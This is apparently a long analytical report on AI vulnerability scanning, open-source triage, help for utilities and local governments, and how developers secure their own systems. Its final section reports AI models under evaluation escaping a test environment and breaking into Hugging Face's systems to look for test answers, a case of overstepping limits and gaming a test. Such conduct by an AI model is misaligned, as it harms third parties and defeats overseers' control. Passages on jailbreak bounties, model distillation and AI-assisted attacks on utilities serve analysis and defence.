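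The two exploited flaws are harder to interpret. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports VulnCheck's wider figure for the first half of 2026, when attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442, so two is low, but the numbers are too small to conclude much. A flaw can also go unexploited because defenders fixed it in time, which is the purpose of a project like Glasswing.

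In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Flaws that others already knew about appear under "withdrawn", a category of 419 that also includes entries Anthropic merely edited. Garrity therefore misread the rise in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November (his article also gives 1,654) as proof of an earlier warning that the longer Anthropic holds its findings, the more likely others are to find and fix the flaws first. This does happen, since in September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and attackers can presumably repeat a discovery as easily as researchers can.

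Anthropic's explanation clears up the statistic but makes the company look worse, because Anthropic says it had sent maintainers many of the same flaws more than once. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard showed 3,225. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of new duplicates, so perhaps a third of the unchecked reports repeated something Anthropic had already found. Sorting out repeats takes much of the effort in triage, and volunteers seem to have done that work here.

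Garrity also questioned how Anthropic's "true positive" rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates piled up. This is possible because Anthropic counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will not fix as true positives. The rate therefore measures what share of reported bugs are real, but maintainers also need to know whether a bug is new and worth fixing.

On severity, the evidence supports Garrity. Among the flaws that both had rated by September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* examined 27 findings and found that the ratings disagreed for 14, with the model's too high in 13. For one of these, a flaw in the storage program MinIO, Mythos's rating was critical and an outside firm's was high. MinIO settled on medium, because an attacker would already need a powerful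 credential and could then only read data. A model that has only the source code can easily miss such conditions, so a maintainer who starts with the flaws it rates highest may fix less serious ones first.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits when people believe that most reported flaws do not matter and that they need help finding the few that do. This is a reason to check Garrity's interpretations, some of which have been wrong, but his counts come mostly from public records and anyone can repeat them.

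Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected on different grounds. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In an earlier essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he had compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms.

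The queues at both ends seem to explain the low number of patches. The ledger partly answers the complaint about trust, since Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a finding after publishing its hash. But a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real, and outside firms had not checked 83% of the candidates by November. Schneier is partly right about other models, since Mythos Preview's clear lead was in writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

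Anthropic's defenders can reply that the ledger leaves out most of Project Glasswing, because it covers only Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software and not what partners find in their own code. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October. By those figures, about 4% of the verified flaws came from the open-source work that Garrity examined. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

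The survey is a fair correction to anyone who judges the whole project by the ledger, but it is weak evidence that the flaws were fixed, because fewer than half of the partners who answered said how many they had patched. Outsiders also cannot check the 129,000 figure. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox are better evidence.

Anthropic cannot publish the details of flaws that maintainers are still fixing, so any public record will run months behind the work. But Anthropic has also been slow by its own rules. In June Garrity found ten flaws that Anthropic had not published within its 90-day limit, though the policy allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and wider exceptions in unusual cases.

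### What curl did with 45 reports

The fullest account from a project that receives vulnerability reports comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that the curl team, led by Daniel Stenberg, had fixed more vulnerabilities in three months than in either of the previous two years, and that Stenberg used AI himself and was impressed by it.

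Stenberg was less impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), published in May, describes the model's scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan reported five vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed the other three as false. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", as SecurityWeek reported, and saw no sign that it found deeper problems than earlier tools had.

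curl is a hard test for any scanner, because so many people and programs have already searched it. But the code was hardly free of flaws. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In October it brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, and according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, shipped fixes for 21 others with it. Other tools and researchers evidently found a good deal that the May scan had missed.

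In late October Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, signed the project up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. An automated email on 5 November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg opened a public issue for each claimed vulnerability and spread the work over several days to avoid overloading his team.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final tally. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. These figures replace the interim count of 34 reports used by VulnCheck and several news articles.

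Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these 45. Part of the difference is because curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

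Even correct reports take time to handle. Stenberg found them far too long, even when the problem was small. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. When he published his account, eleven of the bugs were still open. They were also mostly theoretical, in that no user had run into them. He noted that someone else would probably have reported the same flaws if Anthropic had not, but he may reconsider taking part if future reports are as trivial.

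Anthropic's own test of the scanner had produced much better results. Penetration testers examined 97 findings from an early version, covering 48 projects, and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. All 97 were rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), whereas curl's were nearly all rated low. The testers also applied Anthropic's criteria, while Stenberg's team applied its own. The test is therefore a poor guide to what a well-maintained project will get in its first bundle.

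### Who checks the reports

AI developers have tried assigning triage to their own engineers, security firms, experts who work alongside the maintainers, and the maintainers themselves.

Anthropic began by having six outside firms check the candidate flaws. This is the most careful arrangement, but the firms had reached only 17% of the candidates by November. They also cannot settle every case, because only a project's maintainers know which uses of their software they promise to keep safe. More firms would speed up the checking, but maintainers would then receive reports faster than they can patch the flaws.

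*Patch the Planet*, which OpenAI announced in June, goes further. OpenAI pays researchers to work with maintainers using its models, and founded the programme with the security company Trail of Bits, in collaboration with HackerOne and Calif. The researchers first ask maintainers what they want, then check flaws and patches and remove duplicates before anything reaches the project. More than 30 projects had signed up by the launch, including curl, Python and Go. Projects also receive ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's models and conditional access to Codex Security. In a first five-day sprint, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review and built testing tools that the projects can keep using. Maintainers accepted dozens of patches.

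This is probably the best kind of help for a small project, because it comes with someone to do the work. But it is hard to scale. Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects by November, and each Patch the Planet engagement takes up skilled people who are in short supply.

Google's approach to patches is similar but narrower. It sends AI-written fixes to projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, its long-running free testing service for open-source software. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Google tests that each patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks nothing else, and during the beta its engineers review every patch before sending it. So far the patches cover only memory errors in C and C++ code. Maintainers get a finished patch to accept or reject, which is less work than handling a bug report.

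OSS Scanner leaves maintainers to check the flaws it reports. Anthropic launched it on 8 October after finding that its own staff and contractors could not keep up with the reviewing. By then they had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that the reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Maintainers join by submitting a description of their project and a test environment with no internet access. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that 116 requests had come in by the time of the announcement.

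The terms are sensible given that the reports may be wrong. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding and tells the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or go back to receiving only checked ones. They can also specify which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and how it should rate severity, and a project with curl's experience would benefit from doing so.

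Some projects are very happy with raw reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's, and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". His praise appeared in the launch announcement alongside other good news, so it is worth comparing with Stenberg's account. The two do not conflict, since OpenSSL has engineers to receive the reports, and Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more.

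curl has also tried letting the public help. Stenberg's project now publishes more of its vulnerability reports early, so that anyone can comment on whether a flaw is real, propose a fix or review an advisory. Attackers can read them too, which is tolerable for minor flaws like the 45 but would be reckless for a serious one.

The right kind of funding can support any of these arrangements. In March seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers triage reports and fix the flaws. The Open Source Security Foundation and its project Alpha-Omega manage the grants, and Anthropic later also made Alpha-Omega a partner in helping maintainers process reports. The Atlantic Council welcomed the grants as a genuine start and asked for similar support for other funds.

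Anthropic's own fund is larger but consists of credits. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits in August, on top of $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security organisations. According to TNW (2026), the fund supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. The redesigns could matter most in the long run because they reduce the number of reports, though Stenberg's figures suggest a limit. He estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents a common kind of mistake, would have avoided only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities this year.

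Credits also pay for scans and draft patches, which are already cheap. They do not pay a maintainer to read them, and most of the fixes at curl still needed a person. A library that two volunteers maintain in the evenings would probably benefit more from a place in Patch the Planet or a grant for paid hours than from credits. It should stay out of OSS Scanner until it has dealt with the reports it already has.

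## Help for utilities, hospitals and local government

The volunteers behind curl can repair the flaws that a model finds because they control the code. Water utilities, like most hospitals, town councils and small power companies, buy their software and machinery from other companies and usually have no code of their own to scan. These organisations need people, money and newer equipment more than better models, but AI developers have mostly offered them models.

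### Why a better model helps these defenders least

These organisations have few people who could act on a model's output. In a 2024 survey, 80% of local governments had fewer than five employees dedicated to security, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that supports state and local governments, said that a city or county office may have one person for all its IT or security work. Water systems tend to be very small. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) counts about 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer and roughly 5,000 larger ones.

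Utilities, hospitals and local governments keep machines in use long after the makers stop issuing patches. Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping a pump that keeps a town's pipes under pressure, or shutting down a hospital scanner when patients have appointments. Hospitals often cannot patch a medical device themselves, because its manufacturer has to test and supply the update.

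In July 2026, attackers disrupted US water systems through their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They didn't need a new software flaw, because many of the PLCs were connected directly to the internet through a cellular modem, often with a default or weak password. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that month, and that in some cases the attackers also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Officials suspect Iran but have not formally attributed the attacks.

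SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports CISA's view that the attacks caused no significant disruption. That may be true nationally, but some towns were disrupted. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes flooding and lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA's 30 July alert (2026) mentions boil-water notices and utilities that had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period.

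On 7 April, the FBI and CISA had warned about attacks of this kind in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). More than three months later, many controllers were still exposed. A warning achieves little if nobody at the utility reads it or has time to drive out to the pump stations.

AI makes this worse mainly by helping attackers find and enter weak utilities faster. US agencies have since warned of attackers using AI-assisted scripts to look for vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*. In an earlier case in Mexico, someone used Claude and GPT models against government bodies, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that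 Claude identified a system connected to the plant's machinery as a promising target. The attacker failed to get into the machinery. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found that the models made publicly known methods much quicker to use but produced no new ones. Small utilities can now rely less on being overlooked.

### What a water utility would need, step by step

The imaginary town with two operators, a part-time IT contractor and fifteen-year-old control equipment would have to begin with an inventory of its controllers, the software they run and the ways to connect to them. The contractor can check the utility's internet addresses with Shodan and Censys, search engines that list devices reachable from the open internet, or ask CISA to scan them. But an equipment supplier may have fitted a cellular modem years ago without telling anyone, and CISA warns that routine scans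 can miss these, so somebody has to visit each pump station and open the cabinets. An AI model could then help turn the photographs, invoices and old manuals into a usable list.

The next job is to take the controllers off the open internet. Two operators who cover several sites at night may need to connect from home. Under CISA's advice, utilities can keep the remote access they need but should send every connection through a secure gateway, a single guarded entry point that checks who is connecting, preferably with a second factor as well as a password. A firewall should then let only known machines connect to the controllers. The town has to buy the gateway and pay someone to set it up.

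The contractor should also replace default passwords and turn each controller's key switch, where it has one, to the "run" position. That position blocks changes to the program, so a program that has already been altered would stay in place. The contractor must therefore first compare the program with a known good copy, because at least one victim of the July attacks found altered programs at several sites. A model could do the comparison and explain the differences if the utility still has a good copy. The model should work from files, since probing a live controller of that age can make it fail.

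After these steps, the town can use planned downtime to patch the controllers that the manufacturer still supports. The FBI and EPA advise replacing or isolating the others and, if replacement has to wait, using compensating controls and setting a firm retirement date. The contractor has just installed most of those controls. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told SecureWorld that utilities will never patch fast enough and should limit what an intruder can reach. For this plant, that would mean keeping the computer that handles email and bills on a separate network from the pumps.

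Finally, the town needs a tested recovery plan. It should keep a clean copy of every controller's program where an intruder cannot change it, and test that the copy restores a working controller. The operators should also practise running the plant by hand, so that they know which valves to turn, how often to read the tank levels and who takes the night shift. The harm in July depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.

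An AI model could speed up the reading, comparing and drafting in almost all of these steps, but it cannot do the site visits, the purchases or the rehearsals. None of the steps needs a model that can find unknown flaws. That ability would be much more useful to the controllers' manufacturer, which owns the code and can send one fix to thousands of plants. Anthropic included equipment vendors as well as operators when it expanded Project Glasswing in June, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*.

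Helping the local firms that install the equipment is also worthwhile. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third-party suppliers, which lets attackers reuse a successful attack at many plants. A supplier that corrects its standard setup and then fixes it for past customers could protect dozens of towns.

### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's largest offer to such organisations is Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced on 3 September 2026. The company committed $1 billion to subsidised use of its Daybreak cyber models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships, and wants defenders to use the subsidy within six months. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to operators of essential services, such as water, wastewater and electricity, and to state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits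 and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started the programme in the US and planned to include partner countries within weeks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* (2026) describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI describes the sum in some places as covering only access, and in others as also covering training and hands-on help. It has not published how the money is split between these. The split matters to a small utility, which would get much more from a visiting engineer than from credits of the same value. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less to provide than their listed price.

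A rough calculation suggests that these defenders lack staff rather than credits. If the whole $1 billion went to the 50,000 or so US water systems, each would get about $20,000. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest simulated network is $168, so $20,000 would pay for about 120 simulated attacks, and the town's part-time contractor would struggle to act on the results of even one.

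After the summer attacks, OpenAI had first made the affected states and utilities a much smaller offer of up to $1 million in credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this to review code and system settings, confirm flaws, write patches and check the fixes while the water kept running. It did not name any utilities or give any numbers. The review of settings was probably the most useful part, since the attackers had got in through insecurely connected controllers.

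To reach local defenders, OpenAI is working with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a division of the Center for Internet Security (CIS) that warns state and local bodies about attacks and helps them afterwards. Their pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training and direct assistance for a first group of public bodies and water systems. OpenAI has not disclosed how many are in the group. CIS (2026) said it would choose participants of different sizes, regions and levels of skill, and would publish guidance and lessons from the pilot. Those lessons may be the pilot's most valuable result if they include failures, because there is very little evidence so far on whether AI helps an organisation with one IT employee.

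The pilot reaches local governments through MS-ISAC, which has recently lost most of its members. Membership was free for more than 20 years because the federal government paid for it, but the Department of Homeland Security ended that funding in 2025 and MS-ISAC began to charge fees. Eight months later it had 5,618 members, down from 18,574, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Many of those that left could not afford the fees, and they are presumably among the organisations that OpenAI most wants to help. CIS describes participants as "including" MS-ISAC members, so former members may still be able to take part, but MS-ISAC will find it harder to share what it learns with organisations that have left.

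OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion defenders have used, or how many utilities, hospitals or towns have fixed something with it. Its September figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces covers all of Daybreak, including security companies, defence bodies and police. OpenAI also said that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half the US population, had attended a meeting. Help Net Security pointed out that this figure measures attendance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the MS-ISAC pilot is due to last six months, so results are unlikely before March 2027.

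### Offers from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a $15 million programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. California and Texas were the first to join, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. The money again takes the form of credits, which can be spent on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Anthropic's coding tool. Smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000, and those that run power, water or transport can ask for more, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. The total would cover only 150 grants of $100,000, so the programme is far smaller than OpenAI's. But $100,000 of scanning could be very useful to a state agency that writes its own tax or benefits software, and state agencies are more likely than small towns to have programmers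 who can fix the flaws it finds.

Anthropic agreed to sell Claude at half price to California's state departments, cities and counties, with free training and technical help (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). The agreement is for general office work, so any benefit to security would be indirect.

Google and Microsoft are contributing to Project Watershed 250, a free six-month pilot for Texas water utilities that the White House and the state launched on 31 August. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that the companies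 are volunteering staff expertise as well as technology. They will test the utilities' defences with authorised attacks, strengthen their systems and supply AI tools.

This pilot is closer to what the imaginary town needs than any of the credit schemes. In *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, Texas Cyber Command, the state agency in charge, promises participants full assessments and "hands‑on remediation support", meaning help with repairs. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and over 3,000 wastewater plants, so volunteers can probably reach only a fraction of them in six months. The companies may also hope that utilities will buy the products after the free period, though buying from a firm that already knows their equipment could be a reasonable choice.

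Texas is unusually well prepared to host the White House's water cybersecurity pilot. Its Cyber Command started in 2025 with $135 million of state money, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026). The federal government wants to extend the pilot to other states, but many of them will have no comparable agency to run it.

### Protection through a security vendor

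A small organisation can also benefit from a frontier model through a security vendor with verified access. The vendor sends an alert, blocks an attack or repairs a setting. This suits the town better than a Daybreak account, because the town's contractor would not have to learn to direct a model or judge its findings.

OpenAI describes its partners' products as tools for "enterprise" defenders, and a utility with no security budget cannot buy them. OpenAI has not said that its subsidy covers partners' fees. If the credits could pay for a partner's staff to visit and fix problems, many of the objections to the scheme would be much weaker.

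Local governments already pool some of their protection through MS-ISAC, which collects data from about 400,000 computers that run its security software, thousands of users of a service that blocks known malicious websites, and nearly 1,100 sensors that monitor networks for intruders. One team watches for all members and can use what it learns from an attack on one county to warn the rest. Adding a better model to such a service would help every member at once, with no extra work for them, but it wouldn't help organisations that have left.

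Vendors that protect many customers are also attractive targets. The US agencies that issued the Siemens warning specifically named outside firms with remote access to controllers as a risk. A utility that gives a vendor remote access should route it through the same gateway everyone else uses.

### Less federal help in the US

Governments can help these organisations in ways that companies cannot, such as by setting rules and paying for staff year after year. The US federal government has been doing less of this. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration had "dramatically downsized" CISA and reorganised its partnership programmes, and that many state and local officials were unsure how far they could rely on the agency. CISA replied that it communicates regularly with state and local partners and gives them threat intelligence, expertise and free tools.

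CISA is smaller than it was, but it still did parts of its response to the July attacks well, issuing an alert within days and a practical guide to finding exposed controllers on 21 August. But it depends on utilities to follow the guide, and the alert refers those that need more help to CISA's regional offices or the EPA. The same administration's current attention to water through the Texas pilot is welcome, but a few months of donated services are a poor substitute for a national service that 18,574 organisations had used. CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money subsidising MS-ISAC in 2025, while OpenAI's $1 billion works out at about $167 million a month.

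The EPA can require water utilities to produce risk assessments and emergency plans, and it can act against critical flaws in an emergency, but it has no clear authority to set broad security rules. In 2023 it issued a memo applying existing regulations to cyber security, then withdrew it after Republican-led states sued and water companies objected. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky therefore consider pilot programmes well intentioned but think they don't address the underlying causes. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would set security standards according to a utility's size and provide $600 million a year for water security. The money is essential to the proposal because fines would do little for a town with only two operators.

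Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), an agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency, federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee and half the usual price for use from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at the same discount, but Daybreak Red stays at full price. A town that runs its own water plant should qualify, but a private hospital or a cooperative electricity company probably would not.

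The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tests some developers' models before release under voluntary agreements. Officials can learn from these tests what attackers may soon be able to do and whether a model's safeguards hold. The results help a water utility with two operators only if someone turns them into advice those operators can follow.

### Britain's plans and the banks

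The British government is trying to build some of the shared defence itself. In July 2026 it announced Cyber Shield, a planned AI system that would find weaknesses in old systems and coordinate repairs across the country. Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, reports that the NCSC and the science and technology ministry will develop it with frontier models and later want to move to products that companies can supply on a large scale. Finding weaknesses is the easier half of the plan, and coordinating repairs will depend on whether hospitals and councils have people to make them.

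On the same day, the government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge with the support of about 60 companies, including Marks & Spencer, Nationwide and Microsoft UK. Signatories promise to make security a board responsibility, join the national early-warning service and adopt Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme. Large companies like these are the least likely to need persuading. The bill that would legally require essential services to patch their systems and report incidents should matter more.

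British banks already have rules of this kind. In a joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that current frontier models exceed what a skilled practitioner can do, at greater speed and lower cost. They want firms to sort and fix flaws faster, using automation where appropriate, control risks from suppliers and open-source software, and consider unsupported equipment when deciding what to invest in. The statement adds no new requirements, but it rests on operational resilience rules that the regulators can enforce, so a bank that ignores it faces a risk of enforcement that an American water utility doesn't.

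### Access agreements with allied governments

OpenAI's clearest results so far come from public agencies that have security experts. By June it had partnerships with EU institutions, France and Germany. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also described access for Poland's national agency and the agency that runs NATO's networks. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure software.

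ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, also used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed that 95% were genuine. This is similar to the share of real problems among the reports to curl, but again the figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

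CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. This seems a very good use of model access, because one national team did the difficult work for every owner of the routers, and a council with a single IT employee only has to install the update.

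NATO's results are harder to judge. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which is heavy use but doesn't show what the alliance fixed.

### Credits, suppliers and the end of the six months

The most common objection to these schemes is that credits don't replace staff. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. A model can identify an exposed controller, but the town's contractor still has to know whether disconnecting it will stop the chlorine pump.

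Supporters of the schemes can reply that a model saves time for people who have little of it. Errol Weiss, security chief at the information-sharing centre for health care, thinks subsidised access can bring essential security to hospitals where they need it most. This is plausible for a hospital group with a security team of ten, which could use a model to sort alerts, read suspicious code and check hundreds of devices against the manufacturers' notices. It is much less convincing for a small town. OpenAI and Anthropic would do better to offer small organisations a specific service, such as finding and closing their exposed connections, than credits to spend.

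Dependence on one supplier is a more manageable problem. The June suspension of Claude's newest models showed that defenders can lose a model overnight, and a utility that had built its monitoring around one developer would have nothing to fall back on. Prices can also rise once staff have learnt one company's tools. Large buyers can protect themselves. ENISA, for example, already uses models from more than one developer. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, as saying that data on the agency's use of the models will help it to "evaluate competing solutions". The town will never make such comparisons, but most of what it needs, including the gateway, the offline backups and the practised manual procedures, keeps working whichever model helped to plan it.

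The six-month limit matters most for help that has to continue, such as monitoring, training new staff and answering calls when something breaks. It matters less for repairs. If recipients use the money to close exposed connections and replace old controllers before March, the benefit will last for years, although they cannot spend model credits on controllers. The government discount will then halve the price for public bodies until the end of 2028, but that is still a new expense for a town that could not afford its MS-ISAC fee.

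The Texas pilot should finish around the end of February, and OpenAI wants defenders to have used the $1 billion by early March, but many states don't start their budget year until 1 July. Unless the organisers extend the help, a utility that discovers in February what it needs may have to wait four months for any state money to pay for it.

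## Defending the AI developers' own systems

AI developers hold a lot of information that attackers want, besides the models themselves. When a water utility asks an AI model about weak points in its systems, or a bank has a model scan its code, a description of those weaknesses goes to the developer's computers. In 2026 developers also became a source of intrusions, when models being tested broke into other organisations' systems. Outside defenders now help to protect developers, and sometimes need protection from intrusions by the developers' models.

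### What a developer has to guard

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole the weights of a restricted model could run it without the filters, identity checks and monitoring that limit its use, and the developer could never take it back. A rival can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers against the developer's terms. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, warned a US House subcommittee about this practice, known as adversarial distillation, in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). The copy gains abilities from the original but none of its safeguards, so developers also have to watch for customers who collect answers on an industrial scale.

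Developers also need to guard access to restricted models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting it to chosen partners. An earlier lapse had left details of the model in a database that anyone could open.

Source code reveals a company's methods, and an intruder who could change it might tamper with widely used products, as the SolarWinds attackers did. Customer data include the code and system descriptions that defenders submit. Developers also keep lists of unfixed flaws. In November Anthropic knew of many confirmed flaws that it had not managed to report to maintainers, and anyone who stole that list would have a supply of zero-days.

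The simplest way to protect customer data is not to store it, but developers use stored data to look for misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for business customers that tries to avoid this trade-off by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring.

Test environments are unusual because the developer has to keep the model in as well as intruders out. To find out how dangerous a model can be, testers switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public. Preventing harm then depends mostly on how well the test environment contains the model.

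### What outsiders contribute

Anthropic runs two bug bounties with the bounty company HackerOne. One covers technical flaws in Anthropic's systems, and the other, open only by invitation, covers universal jailbreaks. *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) announced an extension of the second in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and early access to safeguards Anthropic had not yet deployed. Criminals would presumably pay much more for a working jailbreak of one of today's models, so such a bounty mainly attracts people who would never sell to them. It still gives those people a legal way to test a product and someone to report to.

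Hired testers, such as the outside teams that spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, can go further because they work under contract and the developer can show them things it keeps from the public. Independent researchers choose their own targets, so they may look where the developer did not think to send anyone. The Amazon researchers whose report led to the suspension of Fable 5 found something that Anthropic's testers had not reported.

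Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. This could help when, for example, a criminal banned by one company opens an account with another, or when a jailbreak works on several companies' models.

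Meserole said companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to tell each other, and on whether the government might have to publish what they tell it in confidence. Meserole also wants the channel to carry a few warnings that people can act on rather than many that they can't. Outsiders cannot judge how well the channel works because it is private. It also doesn't reach everyone who might need a warning, since neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer was a member.

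### How Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The models got out of the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to look for them. They reached some internal data, several credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI's customers lost no data.

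The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags suspicious activity. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents under test have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making changes. |
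| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert. |
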